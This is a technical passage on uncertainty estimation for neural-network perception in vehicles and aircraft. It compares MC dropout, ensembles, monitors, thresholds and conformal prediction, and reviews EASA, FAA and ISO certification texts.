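When the window in the traffic light example contains two green frames and three red ones, the entropy formula gives 0.97 bits of uncertainty and counts all of it as epistemic. But every member classified its frame correctly, and all of them would have agreed on any single frame. The formula assumes that all predictions are for the same input, so it can't distinguish disagreement between members from a change in the scene.

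This confusion is worst for objects close to the car. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pole 3 metres to the side moves about 2 pixels in the image as the car approaches from 100 metres to 92.8 metres. It moves 84 pixels as the car approaches from 20 metres to 12.8 metres. Without motion correction, rolling dropout would compare the pole with whatever was behind it after the larger shift.

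The entropies for unlisted signs also include this effect. Averaging a single network's predictions over a sequence raised the entropy by 0.92 bits, and rotating five members added another 0.43 bits, so about two-thirds of the total rise came from averaging over frames. That part doesn't measure how much separately trained members disagree, but it can still be useful, since a network that changes its answer with small changes in the view has a weak basis for any of its answers.

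A developer could separate the effect of changing input from disagreement between the models by running each ensemble member on at least two frames. Differences between one member's predictions come from changes in the input, and any additional differences between members come from the models. With five members at 20 frames per second, this takes ten frames, or 0.45 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 16 metres. The Zenseact sequences are long enough for this test, but Meding and colleagues report only the entropy of the averaged predictions.

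### When tracking fails

DESOT depends on the tracker to link the right image crops. Bodin and Meding looked at sequences in which the network misclassified the first frame but not the last. In most of them, a passing car, a branch or another object hid the sign, or the tracker had gradually lost it. Averaging over the sequence compensated for some of these bad crops.

The test was probably easier for DESOT than real driving would be. A person had marked the sign in the last frame, and the tracker located it in the ten frames before, so the crops tended to be best at the end. In a vehicle, the tracker has to follow the object forward in time. If it drifts, the newest crops are the worst, and they matter most for the next decision.

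Tracking errors distort the uncertainty estimate in different ways. If the tracker drifts onto the background, the members' predictions may change and raise the uncertainty, which gives a warning. If it confuses two pedestrians who cross paths, the average combines predictions for two people, and the uncertainty may stay low because both have the same label. If it loses an object and starts a new track, the earlier predictions are lost and only a single prediction is available.

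Restarted tracks are a particular danger when an ensemble rotates its members across frames. In the Tempe crash, the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. If members disagree about an object, rotating them makes its label change from frame to frame, so such software would keep deleting the evidence of disagreement. The tracker therefore has to link objects by position and movement, even when their labels change.

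Object detection adds the problem of missed objects. If one of five members misses a cyclist, the track has a gap every fifth frame, and the software has to decide whether the cyclist was hidden or the member failed to detect them. Meding and colleagues suggest trying three-dimensional detection next and merging the predictions with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements of a moving object. A search of preprints since 2024 found no such test, and no test of DESOT or Rolling Monte Carlo Dropout on any other new task.

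## How does a system act on the uncertainty estimate?

An uncertainty estimate makes the vehicle safer only if some rule connects it to an action. Usually a run-time monitor compares the estimate with a threshold and, if the estimate is too high, rejects the output and triggers a fallback.

When the monitor rejects an uncertain "pedestrian" box, it is safer to discard only the label and keep the object, so that the planner treats it as an unknown obstacle. If the monitor discards the whole box, the planner treats that part of the road as empty.

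The fallbacks differ in how much time they need. A car can compare the camera's output with a lidar return almost immediately. To stop from 100 km/h, it needs 4 seconds and 55 metres when braking at 7 metres per second squared. A driver has to look up and understand the scene before taking over. An aircraft can abort a landing and climb away, but a later warning leaves it less room to do so. A system can therefore use several thresholds, with a low one for a minor action such as checking a second sensor and a high one for an emergency stop.

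### One thousand detections, fifty errors

Suppose a detector produces 1,000 detections, each with an uncertainty between 0 and 1, and 50 of them are wrong. The table shows the results at four uncertainty thresholds. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Reject above | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Detections accepted | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
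| 0.6 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 970 | 3.1% |
| 0.4 | 35 | 15 | 65 | 900 | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 44 | 6 | 256 | 700 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 46 | 4 | 454 | 500 | 0.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 catches 15 more errors but adds 55 false alarms, or about 4 per error. Lowering it further to 0.2 adds 21 false alarms for each extra error caught, and going from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 99. If the developer judges a missed error to be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best of these thresholds is 0.2. The system then loses 30% of its detections, most of them correct.

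The loss of availability can be much larger for the whole vehicle than for single detections. At a threshold of 0.4, the monitor rejects one detection in ten. If a frame contains ten detections and the rejections are independent, only 35% of frames have none, and a car that braked at every rejection would brake in the other 65%. The designers could count only objects near the planned path, or wait until an object has been uncertain for three frames in a row. At 30 frames per second, waiting adds 67 milliseconds. It removes fewer false alarms than one might hope, because successive frames are similar.

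### Measuring the errors that remain

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, measured this trade-off with two shares of all outputs. The remaining error rate is the share that is accepted but wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that is accepted and right. In the example, a threshold of 0.4 gives a remaining error rate of 1.5% and a remaining accuracy rate of 88.5%.

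One study compared an ensemble of seven small networks with MC dropout using 100 samples and three single-pass methods. The ensemble gave the best overall trade-off on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, rejecting about 23% of the images could reduce the remaining errors from almost 12% to 2% of all images. More than half of the rejected images had been classified correctly, so the remaining correct classifications fell to 75% of all images. On traffic signs, the ordinary softmax score did about as well as MC dropout at moderate thresholds, but even at the strictest threshold it left more errors than the other methods.

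A developer can choose a threshold by counting errors in this way only if the test errors resemble those the vehicle will make. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) argue that nobody can assume this, because some of the conditions that will cause errors are unknown. They instead have the developer choose an acceptable false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs the monitor may reject, and find the threshold that gives this rate on validation data.

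The table shows their results for European traffic signs with targets of 1% and 10% false alarms. All values are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy without monitor | Accepted, 1% target | Accuracy on accepted | Accepted, 10% target | Accuracy on accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, softmax | 79 | 89 | 88 | 74 | 96 |
| MC dropout | 80 | 88 | 88 | 69 | 98 |
| Deep ensemble | 81 | 84 | 94 | 68 | 99 |

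These figures imply that, with the 10% target, the monitors rejected about 10% of the single network's correct outputs, 15% of MC dropout's and 17% of the ensemble's. Some of the ensemble's higher accuracy therefore comes from rejecting more outputs. Weiss and Tonella found no method that was best on every dataset and at every threshold, though ensembles had the best average rank. They judge that the single network's softmax score did better than MC dropout.

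The same rule can reduce availability far more when conditions change. With a 10% target, the single network's monitor accepted 88% of clean handwritten digits but only 49% of corrupted ones. Accuracy on the accepted corrupted digits was 96%, compared with 76% without a monitor. Whether that is a good result depends on how the system handles the rejected digits.

A small ensemble also limits the choice of threshold. In Weiss and Tonella's tests, ensembles ranked best when uncertainty was measured as the share of passes that disagree with the final answer. With five members, this share moves in steps of 20 percentage points, so there may be no threshold that gives exactly 1% false alarms. Average confidence and entropy avoid this problem because they vary continuously.

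### Warnings before a simulated car leaves the road

A wrong output does not always cause an accident, but several small errors together can. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) therefore tested whether uncertainty rises before a simulated car leaves its track. The car drove at 30 mph, steered by a network directly from camera images. The uncertainty was the variance of the network's predicted steering angles.

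The networks were trained on sunny images. The 265 failures came from runs in extreme weather or darkness, runs in milder rain, fog and snow, and sunny runs with deliberately faulty networks. The researchers took the highest uncertainty in each time window of normal driving, fitted a gamma distribution to these values, and set the threshold from its upper tail. They compared the two methods with SelfOracle, which detects unfamiliar images, and ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image regions that influence the network.

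The table gives averages over the three groups of runs. Precision is the share of alarms that preceded a real failure.

| Monitor | Failures detected 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before | Precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, 32 samples | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Deep ensemble, 50 members | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
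| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% | Over 100 times the ensemble's |

MC dropout detected nearly as many failures as the ensembles, but almost two-thirds of its alarms were false. Its precision was no better with 128 samples than with 32. Small ensembles were faster than MC dropout, as Grewal and colleagues conclude, because they used fewer passes. Each pass took about 0.4 milliseconds both with 32 dropout samples and with 50 ensemble members. The 50-member ensemble had far fewer false alarms at a roughly similar running time. It used more memory, 1.37 GB against 635 MB for dropout, although each network takes up only 4.7 MB.

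In extreme weather, only the 50-member ensemble raised no false alarms, although according to the paper's abstract, ensembles detected most failures without any. With five members, 58% of the alarms were false. The researchers also reported each method at the confidence level that suited it best, with an expected false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the ensembles and 1% for MC dropout.

Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate is high for a vehicle. With one-second windows, it gives 3.6 false alarms per hour of normal driving, and a 1% rate gives 36. The precision in the table is this high only because the test contained so many failures. If a car had one real failure in 1,000 hours, a monitor with 3.6 false alarms per hour would raise 3,600 false alarms for every real failure.

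Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator that found three seconds enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. Braking to a stop from 100 km/h takes longer than three seconds. The warnings in their own study had no effect on the car, so the study shows how often a fallback would have started in time, not how often it would have worked.

### Slowing down in steps

The defensive-perception envelope of Vogt and colleagues allows for several uncertainty thresholds. As uncertainty rises, it can warn the system, slow the vehicle and finally bring it to a safe state, whereas a single threshold allows only normal driving or an emergency response. They tested the uncertainty estimate with five dropout passes on recorded images, not in a vehicle. For a network trained on daytime street scenes, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.68 by day and 0.77 at night. For one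 trained in clear weather, it was 0.74 in clear weather, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. The estimate was therefore useful in unfamiliar conditions, but correlations of this size leave many badly segmented images with ordinary uncertainty. They do not support the paper's statement that the method guarantees the expected performance.

Averaging uncertainty over the whole image also works better for detecting a change to night or snow than for detecting an individual object the model is uncertain about. In an image of 1280 by 720 pixels, a pedestrian covering 2,000 pixels with an uncertainty of 0.6 raises the average by only 0.0013. Small changes in the background would also trigger a threshold low enough to detect that increase.

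Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, used a network's uncertainty to reduce the speed of a real racing car on a track marked by cones. The network predicts whether the track ahead is straight or turns left or right, with three degrees of sharpness for each direction. It assigns belief to sets of these classes, such as "medium or hard left", in a single pass, without Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble. A separate system finds the cones and plans the path, so the uncertainty can only lower the speed that the planner requests.

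| Entropy of the prediction | Speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | As requested |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Throttle cut |

On a regular course, the car mostly ran at the requested speed and slowed at tighter or more ambiguous turns. With fallen or randomly placed cones, it slowed for long periods and often nearly stopped. Manchingal and colleagues report the car's speed over time, but not how often it left the track or hit a cone with and without the rule. The experiment therefore shows that the control loop works, but not whether it makes the car safer.

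The thresholds are also permissive. With seven classes, entropy cannot exceed 2.81 bits, and an even split between four of them gives 2 bits. The car would therefore keep its full requested speed even when the network gave equal probability to a straight and each of the three left turns. When the network misclassified a hard right turn as an easy left one, the mean entropy was 2.31 bits, which would reduce the speed only to 80%.

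Steps this close together can also make a car speed up and slow down repeatedly as the estimate fluctuates. A common remedy in control systems is to slow down when the estimate rises above one threshold and speed up again only when it falls below a lower one. The last step needs more care on a public road, because a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

### The same estimate under different rules

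The choice of decision rule can matter as much as the choice of uncertainty estimate. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, studied this on photographs of the retina in which a network marks blood vessels. The system accepts the network's output for some pixels and leaves the rest to a human. Uncertainty was estimated either with MC dropout, using 30 passes, or with test-time augmentation, which runs one unchanged network on six flipped or rotated copies of the image and compares the results.

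One rule applies a fixed threshold to every image. Another sends the most uncertain quarter of each image to the human. The last multiplies the uncertainty $u$ by how close the predicted probability $p$ is to an even split:

$$s = u\,\bigl(1 - 2\,|p-0.5|\bigr)$$

With $u = 0.05$, a pixel at $p = 0.52$ scores 0.048, while one at $p = 0.92$ scores 0.008 and is more likely to be accepted.

| Method | Rule | Pixels left to the human | Fall in error rate on accepted pixels |
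|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Fixed threshold | 33.4% | 26.5% |
| MC dropout | Quarter of each image | 25.0% | 42.4% |
| MC dropout | Combined score | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Augmentation | Fixed threshold | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Augmentation | Quarter of each image | 25.0% | 79.5% |
| Augmentation | Combined score | 12.1% | 55.1% |

With the same dropout passes, the combined score reduced the error rate almost twice as much as the fixed threshold did and left a third as many pixels to the human. Temperature scaling did not improve the decisions. Maganti concludes that researchers should judge uncertainty estimates by the decisions they lead to.

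The study is less convincing as evidence against MC dropout. It measured dropout uncertainty as mutual information, which leaves out ambiguity common to all passes. Pixels on vessel edges often have this kind of ambiguity, and the combined score helps partly because it restores that information. The network also applied dropout only before the last layer, which is a weak position for detecting errors. Augmentation was three times as fast (0.86 seconds against 2.65), probably because the software reran the whole network for each dropout sample instead of caching the output of the earlier layers.

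The study lacks two baselines. It gives no decision results for its five-member ensemble, even though the ensemble ranked errors better than MC dropout (AUROC 0.83 against 0.72). It also treats the single network as having no uncertainty, although the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5 would have been an easy uncertainty score to test. For driving, left–right flips may be reasonable augmentation, but rotating a street scene by 90 degrees is not.

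### Checking a runway position

On a landing approach, a system can also use predicted uncertainty to help detect faults by testing whether several measurements are consistent. For example, a network might locate the four corners of a runway in the camera image and predict a standard deviation for each coordinate. Because the system knows the runway's real dimensions, it can calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from these corners. The four corners give eight coordinates, but position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements for checking consistency.

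The software calculates where the corners should appear from the estimated position, takes the difference $r_i$ from each coordinate the network reported, and divides it by the predicted standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the errors are independent and normal and the standard deviations are right, $q$ exceeds 13.8 in one of every 1,000 sound measurements. When $q$ exceeds this threshold, the landing system can reject the position, use another sensor or abort the landing. Satellite navigation receivers use similar checks to find a faulty satellite signal.

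The check is therefore only as reliable as the predicted uncertainty. Suppose the squared differences add up to 16 square pixels. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 1 pixel everywhere, $q$ is 16 and the system rejects the position. If it predicts 2 pixels, $q$ is 4 and the same position passes. Standard deviations that are too large hide faults, while ones that are too small cause needless aborted landings. The check also can't detect an error that moves all four corners consistently. For example, if the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the corners are consistent with each other and the position passes.

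### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold so that a stated share of results will be right, whatever network produced the scores. For a classifier it works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that the network did not see in training.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its true class.
3. Choose the error rate $\alpha$ that is acceptable, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $\hat q$.
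4. For a new input, output every class whose probability is at least $1-\hat q$.

The result is a set of classes that contains the true class with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\hat q$ is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An object with probabilities of 0.60 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "post" gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the planner can prepare for both. A set with many classes can trigger a fallback.

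The same calculation can limit false alarms. The developer collects uncertainty values from correct outputs and uses the value at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold. Weiss and Tonella set their threshold in a similar way, but without the small correction for the limited number of examples. Guaranteeing at most one false alarm in 100,000 windows takes at least 99,999 calibration windows. Grewal and colleagues tested thresholds for that rate using far less normal driving, which required assuming that the fitted distribution was accurate far into its tail.

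Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds for any score, but a poor uncertainty estimate gives larger prediction sets, so the vehicle slows down or hands over control more often. An ensemble with better estimates would give smaller sets at the same coverage.

The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so the error rate can be higher for some groups of them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 objects get sets with several classes, all containing the true class, and the other 700 get a single class, which is wrong for 50 of them. Coverage is the guaranteed 95%, but the system is wrong 7% of the time when it commits to one class. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the objects, the sets could leave out the right class for all of them and still reach 95% coverage. Developers can calibrate rare classes separately if they have enough examples.

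The main assumption is that the new input resembles the calibration data, or more exactly that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A snowy road breaks this assumption if all the calibration images show dry ones, so the guarantee is weakest in unfamiliar conditions, where it matters most. Video also breaks the assumption, because successive frames are related. A thousand successive frames from one drive show mostly the same few objects, so they contain much less evidence than a thousand separate scenes.

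### When every pass agrees on the wrong answer

In the example of 1,000 detections, four errors had an uncertainty below 0.1, and the monitor accepted them even when it rejected half of all detections. If every pass gives the same wrong answer with high confidence, both disagreement and total entropy are close to zero. No useful threshold can separate such an error from a correct detection, and extra passes only repeat the wrong answer.

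MC dropout samples can agree just because the network is large. When Henne and colleagues replaced their small network with VGG16, the samples hardly varied on any of the three datasets, even after they added more dropout layers. They suspect that the large network had learned many redundant paths to the same output, so dropping some changed nothing. An ensemble avoids this problem, but its members usually share their training images, labels and list of classes, so they can all learn the same false shortcut. The 20 networks that were 99% confident about unfamiliar photographs seem to have done this. How independently the members err also matters for certification.

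To catch these errors, a monitor needs information that the passes do not share. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large difference between the rebuilt image and the original suggests that the image is unfamiliar, whatever the steering network predicts. In extreme weather, SelfOracle detected 95% of failures with a precision of 72%, while the five-member ensemble detected all of them with a precision of 42%. SelfOracle scored higher in these conditions on Grewal and colleagues' combined score (92 against 87), although they concluded that ensembles outperform it under all conditions.

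The result was reversed for faulty steering networks on sunny roads. SelfOracle detected only 57% of failures, compared with 92% for the ensemble, because the images were familiar and the fault was in the network. An autoencoder may also miss a small, strange object, since a few poorly reconstructed pixels hardly change the average error.

Other monitors use the network's internal state. Weiss and Tonella describe some that compare its activations with those from training, and one that checks whether predictions made from different layers agree. These monitors can detect unusual processing behind a confident answer, but they still depend on the features the network learned.

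A second type of sensor gives more independent evidence. Lidar measures the distance to a white trailer even if the camera network has labelled it as sky. It can also reveal a missed object if it detects something solid where the camera network has placed no bounding box. The system can check movement without an extra sensor. If a pedestrian appears to jump five metres between frames, the jump is probably a tracking or detection error, even if every ensemble member gives the label high confidence.

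Each added monitor brings its own false alarms. If two monitors each raise 3.6 per hour and either can trigger the fallback, the total can reach 7.2 per hour. The benefit depends on whether the monitors miss the same failures, and this can't be determined from the separate detection rates of SelfOracle and the ensemble. Grewal and colleagues did not test any combination. They expect that adding SelfOracle or ThirdEye to MC dropout would not beat an ensemble and would need more computation. They don't discuss adding SelfOracle to an ensemble, although their results on weather and faulty networks suggest that this pair is more promising.

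## What do safety standards ask of such a network?

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. In type approval, a form of certification for products built in series, the authority examines one design and the manufacturer may then build copies. The developer must supply the evidence, often as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. An uncertainty estimate can support that argument, for example by giving a reason to expect that the system will catch a wrong detection before acting on it.

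In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grants approval in the EU, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does so in the United States. In the EU and Japan, national authorities approve car types under regulations agreed at the United Nations. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the road-safety regulator can investigate and order recalls afterwards. The EU Agency for Railways or a national safety authority authorises trains in the EU.

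The texts these bodies use differ in legal force. Laws and regulations are binding. Guidance describes the evidence an authority expects, but a developer can usually propose another way to reach the same goal. Standards from bodies such as ISO and SAE are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, though a manufacturer that does not follow them may have to justify its own method in more detail.

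### Confidence and monitoring in EASA's guidance

EASA makes specific requests about uncertainty in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them. It is guidance, and EASA describes it as not yet definitive. Under four of its objectives, a developer should design the system to:

- indicate the level of confidence in the network's output, based on actual measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty (EXP-04)
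- monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution (EXP-05)
- monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits (EXP-06)
- monitor whether confidence stays within a specified level (EXP-07).

The system should also record the output of these monitors. EASA therefore expects both a confidence estimate and run-time monitoring, but EXP-04 doesn't specify a method, so a developer could propose MC dropout, a deep ensemble or a calibrated softmax score. As worded, EXP-04 doesn't set a minimum quality either. Network A in the earlier example would provide a confidence level, even a calibrated one, but because it gave every answer a confidence of 0.90, no threshold could separate its mistakes from its correct answers.

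EASA expects developers to reduce aleatoric uncertainty, such as sensor noise, as far as practical and to assess its effect on the whole system. Epistemic uncertainty falls under learning assurance, EASA's term for the evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works on new data. Developers are therefore expected to deal with epistemic uncertainty mainly before release, by covering the operational design domain with appropriate data or refining the domain's definition. An ensemble measures disagreement among its members during operation, which can help with the monitoring objectives but can't replace evidence about the training data.

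EASA also restricts machine learning according to the harm an error could contribute to. Aviation grades software and hardware items from level A (catastrophic) through D (minor) to E (no safety effect), and EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no items at level A or B. It rules out lowering the level of items within such a part, so a developer couldn't build each ensemble member to a lower level on the grounds that the others would catch its errors. Where a design relies on independent items, the developer should check that their errors are uncorrelated.

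### From guidance to rules

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

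In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The proposed issue, which is also guidance, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with no human present.

Projects already under way don't have to wait for the rules. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that EASA applies the concept papers to individual projects through special conditions and similar documents. A special condition is a safety requirement written for a particular product, and the applicant has to meet it even though the concept paper behind it isn't binding.

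NPA 2025-07 responds to the EU AI Act, which is binding law. The Act affects aviation through Article 108, which amends aviation's basic regulation, and other articles do the same for road vehicles and railways. EASA intends the new specifications to support AI first in the aviation areas that Article 108 covers, and possibly in others later. Article 15 of the Act lets developers achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. It does not require an ensemble or an uncertainty estimate for each output.

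### How to check an uncertainty estimate

EASA's concept paper gives developers goals but little detail on how to validate a confidence estimate. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software, goes further. It treats a network as a sensor and its output as a measurement. The report comes from a project that ended in 2021 and is expressly not binding advice.

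Repeating a measurement is one way to find its uncertainty, but a deterministic network gives the same answer to the same image every time. Cima and colleagues list ensembling as a way around this, since each model makes its own measurement, and mention in a footnote that variational dropout can produce several models from one. They also suggest adding noise to the input or treating successive camera frames as repeated measurements, although the spread between frames then includes uncertainty from the sensor.

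They insist that developers say which set of measurements a confidence level refers to. Suppose a network reports 95% intervals for the position of a runway corner. By their interpretation, 95% of these intervals contain the true position over many measurements. If the validation images all came from clear days, there is no assurance that this holds in fog. They also advise checking the calibration of softmax scores carefully, especially if tracking software will use them.

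Learning assurance gives a similar kind of average guarantee:

$$\text{mean error on new inputs} \;<\; \text{error measured in development} + \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the dataset grows. As with conformal prediction, the average error rate can be low even when the rate in one condition, such as a low sun, is high. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend calculating errors separately for different operating conditions.

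Errors may also persist over time, although tracking filters usually assume that errors in successive frames are uncorrelated. If errors were independent and occurred in 1% of frames, the chance that three given consecutive frames were all wrong would be one in a million. If each error instead had a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, that chance would be 0.81%, about 8,000 times as high. Cima and colleagues expect such runs of errors where training data are sparse or the task is harder. A developer who claims that tracking removes isolated mistakes therefore has to measure how long mistakes last.

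### Can a monitor make up for a weak network?

Cima and colleagues discuss ASTM F3269-17, a voluntary standard for unmanned aircraft based on the idea that a network's quality matters less when there is a simple, trusted monitor. The monitor watches a complex function and, when it detects danger, switches control to a simpler recovery function. EASA did not recognise the standard as an accepted way to show compliance.

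One example in their report is an aircraft that taxis along a runway centreline found by a neural network. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, if a conventional vision algorithm disagrees with the network, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The system's designers did not trust the autoencoder enough to use it to enforce safety.

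Cima and colleagues argue that this arrangement can work but does not generally replace assurance of the network itself. Stopping may be safe on a taxiway but not on an active runway. A monitor that recognises other aircraft may be as complex as the network it checks, and even a perfect monitor only detects failures and does not make them less frequent. Their objection is weaker when the monitor's task is much simpler than the network's, as in the runway geometry check described earlier.

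They propose a high assurance level for the network, its tracking filter and its out-of-distribution monitor together, and would not lower it even if a separate safety monitor is present. They leave open whether later work could allow developers some credit for such a monitor.

### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA mainly considers individual applications. Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers should use existing certification processes unless these are clearly inadequate. Early approvals will cover networks that stop learning before deployment, starting with low-criticality functions. The FAA and the applicant settle new questions in an issue paper, which records how one project will show compliance.

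In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. It defines level of confidence as a quantitative statistical assessment of how good the model's output is. This could mean an uncertainty estimate for every image, or a figure calculated once on a test set. A run-time monitor could act only on the per-image estimate, so a developer would need to settle early which meaning applies.

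A working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that both the FAA and EASA could accept. It covers the development of a machine-learning component from requirements and data to checks on the final hardware. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the standard was still a draft, limited to levels C and D and scheduled for publication in mid-2026. They describe the draft without mentioning any particular method of estimating uncertainty. The FAA was concerned that the draft focused too much on the development process and too little on the finished model, while EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking.

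### Roads and railways

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a software bug. It grades hazards by severity, exposure and how well the driver can control the situation. It requires developers to detect and handle faults, which they can do with monitors and diverse redundancy. The standard predates most work on the safety of vehicle AI and does not require a network to estimate its uncertainty.

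A network can also cause a crash without any malfunction. It may label a white trailer as sky even though the processor carried out every calculation correctly. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, which arise when a function is inadequately specified or performs inadequately. Developers look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, reduce the risk and then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They may restrict the function or hand control to a driver, and could use an uncertainty estimate to decide when to do either.

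ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. Its scope includes safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, architectural measures that limit the effects of failures, and the evidence for a safety argument. A developer could present an ensemble or a monitor as an architectural measure, but would still have to show that it reduces risk.

All three ISO documents are voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping is binding in countries that apply it. Under the regulation, manufacturers must have strategies to detect environmental conditions that shorten the sensors' range and to compensate for them, for example by slowing the vehicle or returning control to the driver. This requires run-time monitoring, but a manufacturer can comply without estimating a network's uncertainty.

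When a company makes a significant change to an EU railway, binding rules on risk assessment let it control a hazard by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body assesses the result. A neural network that detects people on the track from camera images has few precedents, so its developer may have to estimate the risk explicitly. The estimate could include the miss rate of an uncertainty monitor, although the rules don't require one.

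| Text | Force | Uncertainty estimate | Run-time monitoring | Ensembles or redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Expected; method open | Expected | Redundancy possible; errors should be uncorrelated |
| Cima and colleagues | Research report | Should be calibrated | Useful, but no substitute for assurance | Names ensembling and variational dropout |
| FAA's six characteristics | Expectations for applicants | Level of confidence expected | Not on the list | Not on the list |
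| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Not required | Fault detection required | Permitted |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Permitted | Permitted as a way to reduce risk | Permitted as a way to reduce risk |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding where applied | Not required | Required for poor sensing conditions | Not required |

### How many errors must a monitor catch?

Whichever text applies, a developer who relies on a monitor has to estimate how often it fails. Suppose it misses a share $p$ of the network's dangerous errors. The probability that it catches all of $n$ independent errors is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a miss rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be no higher than 0.05:

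$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

By the rule of three, the developer needs about 30,000 independent dangerous errors without a miss to show that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. One miss raises the number to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

Published experiments are far smaller; Grewal and colleagues, for example, had 265 simulated driving failures. A monitor that caught all of them would show only that its miss rate is below about 1.1%, even if every failure were independent. Independence is hard to achieve with video. If 30,000 frames with errors come from only 300 encounters, and the monitor tends to catch or miss a whole encounter, the evidence is closer to 300 cases, which can at best show a miss rate below 1%.

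The 30,000 cases also all have to be errors by the network. Suppose the network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of them. An undetected error then occurs once in 10 million hours. Collecting 30,000 natural errors would take 30 million hours, the same time needed to demonstrate the rate of undetected errors directly. The monitor makes the system safer in this example, but it doesn't shorten the test.

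Developers can collect errors faster by provoking them with simulated fog, corrupted images or difficult scenes, but the result then depends on whether those errors resemble the ones that will occur in service. The final test also needs new cases, because a threshold adjusted to catch every error in one collection may miss some in the next. Retraining can change which errors the network makes, so the old count may no longer apply.

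In aviation, testing alone cannot show that a large aircraft meets the usual target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this directly would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or a century of flying by 10,000 aircraft at 3,000 hours a year each. For conventional software, authorities rely on a disciplined development process rather than a measured failure rate. They calculate failure probabilities for the hardware.

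Developers can measure a neural network's error rate. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA expects performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure occurs. It acknowledges that connecting these probabilities with conventional safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. It also wants developers to keep collecting data once the system is in service, to check that the assumptions behind the approval still hold.

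### The public record of approvals

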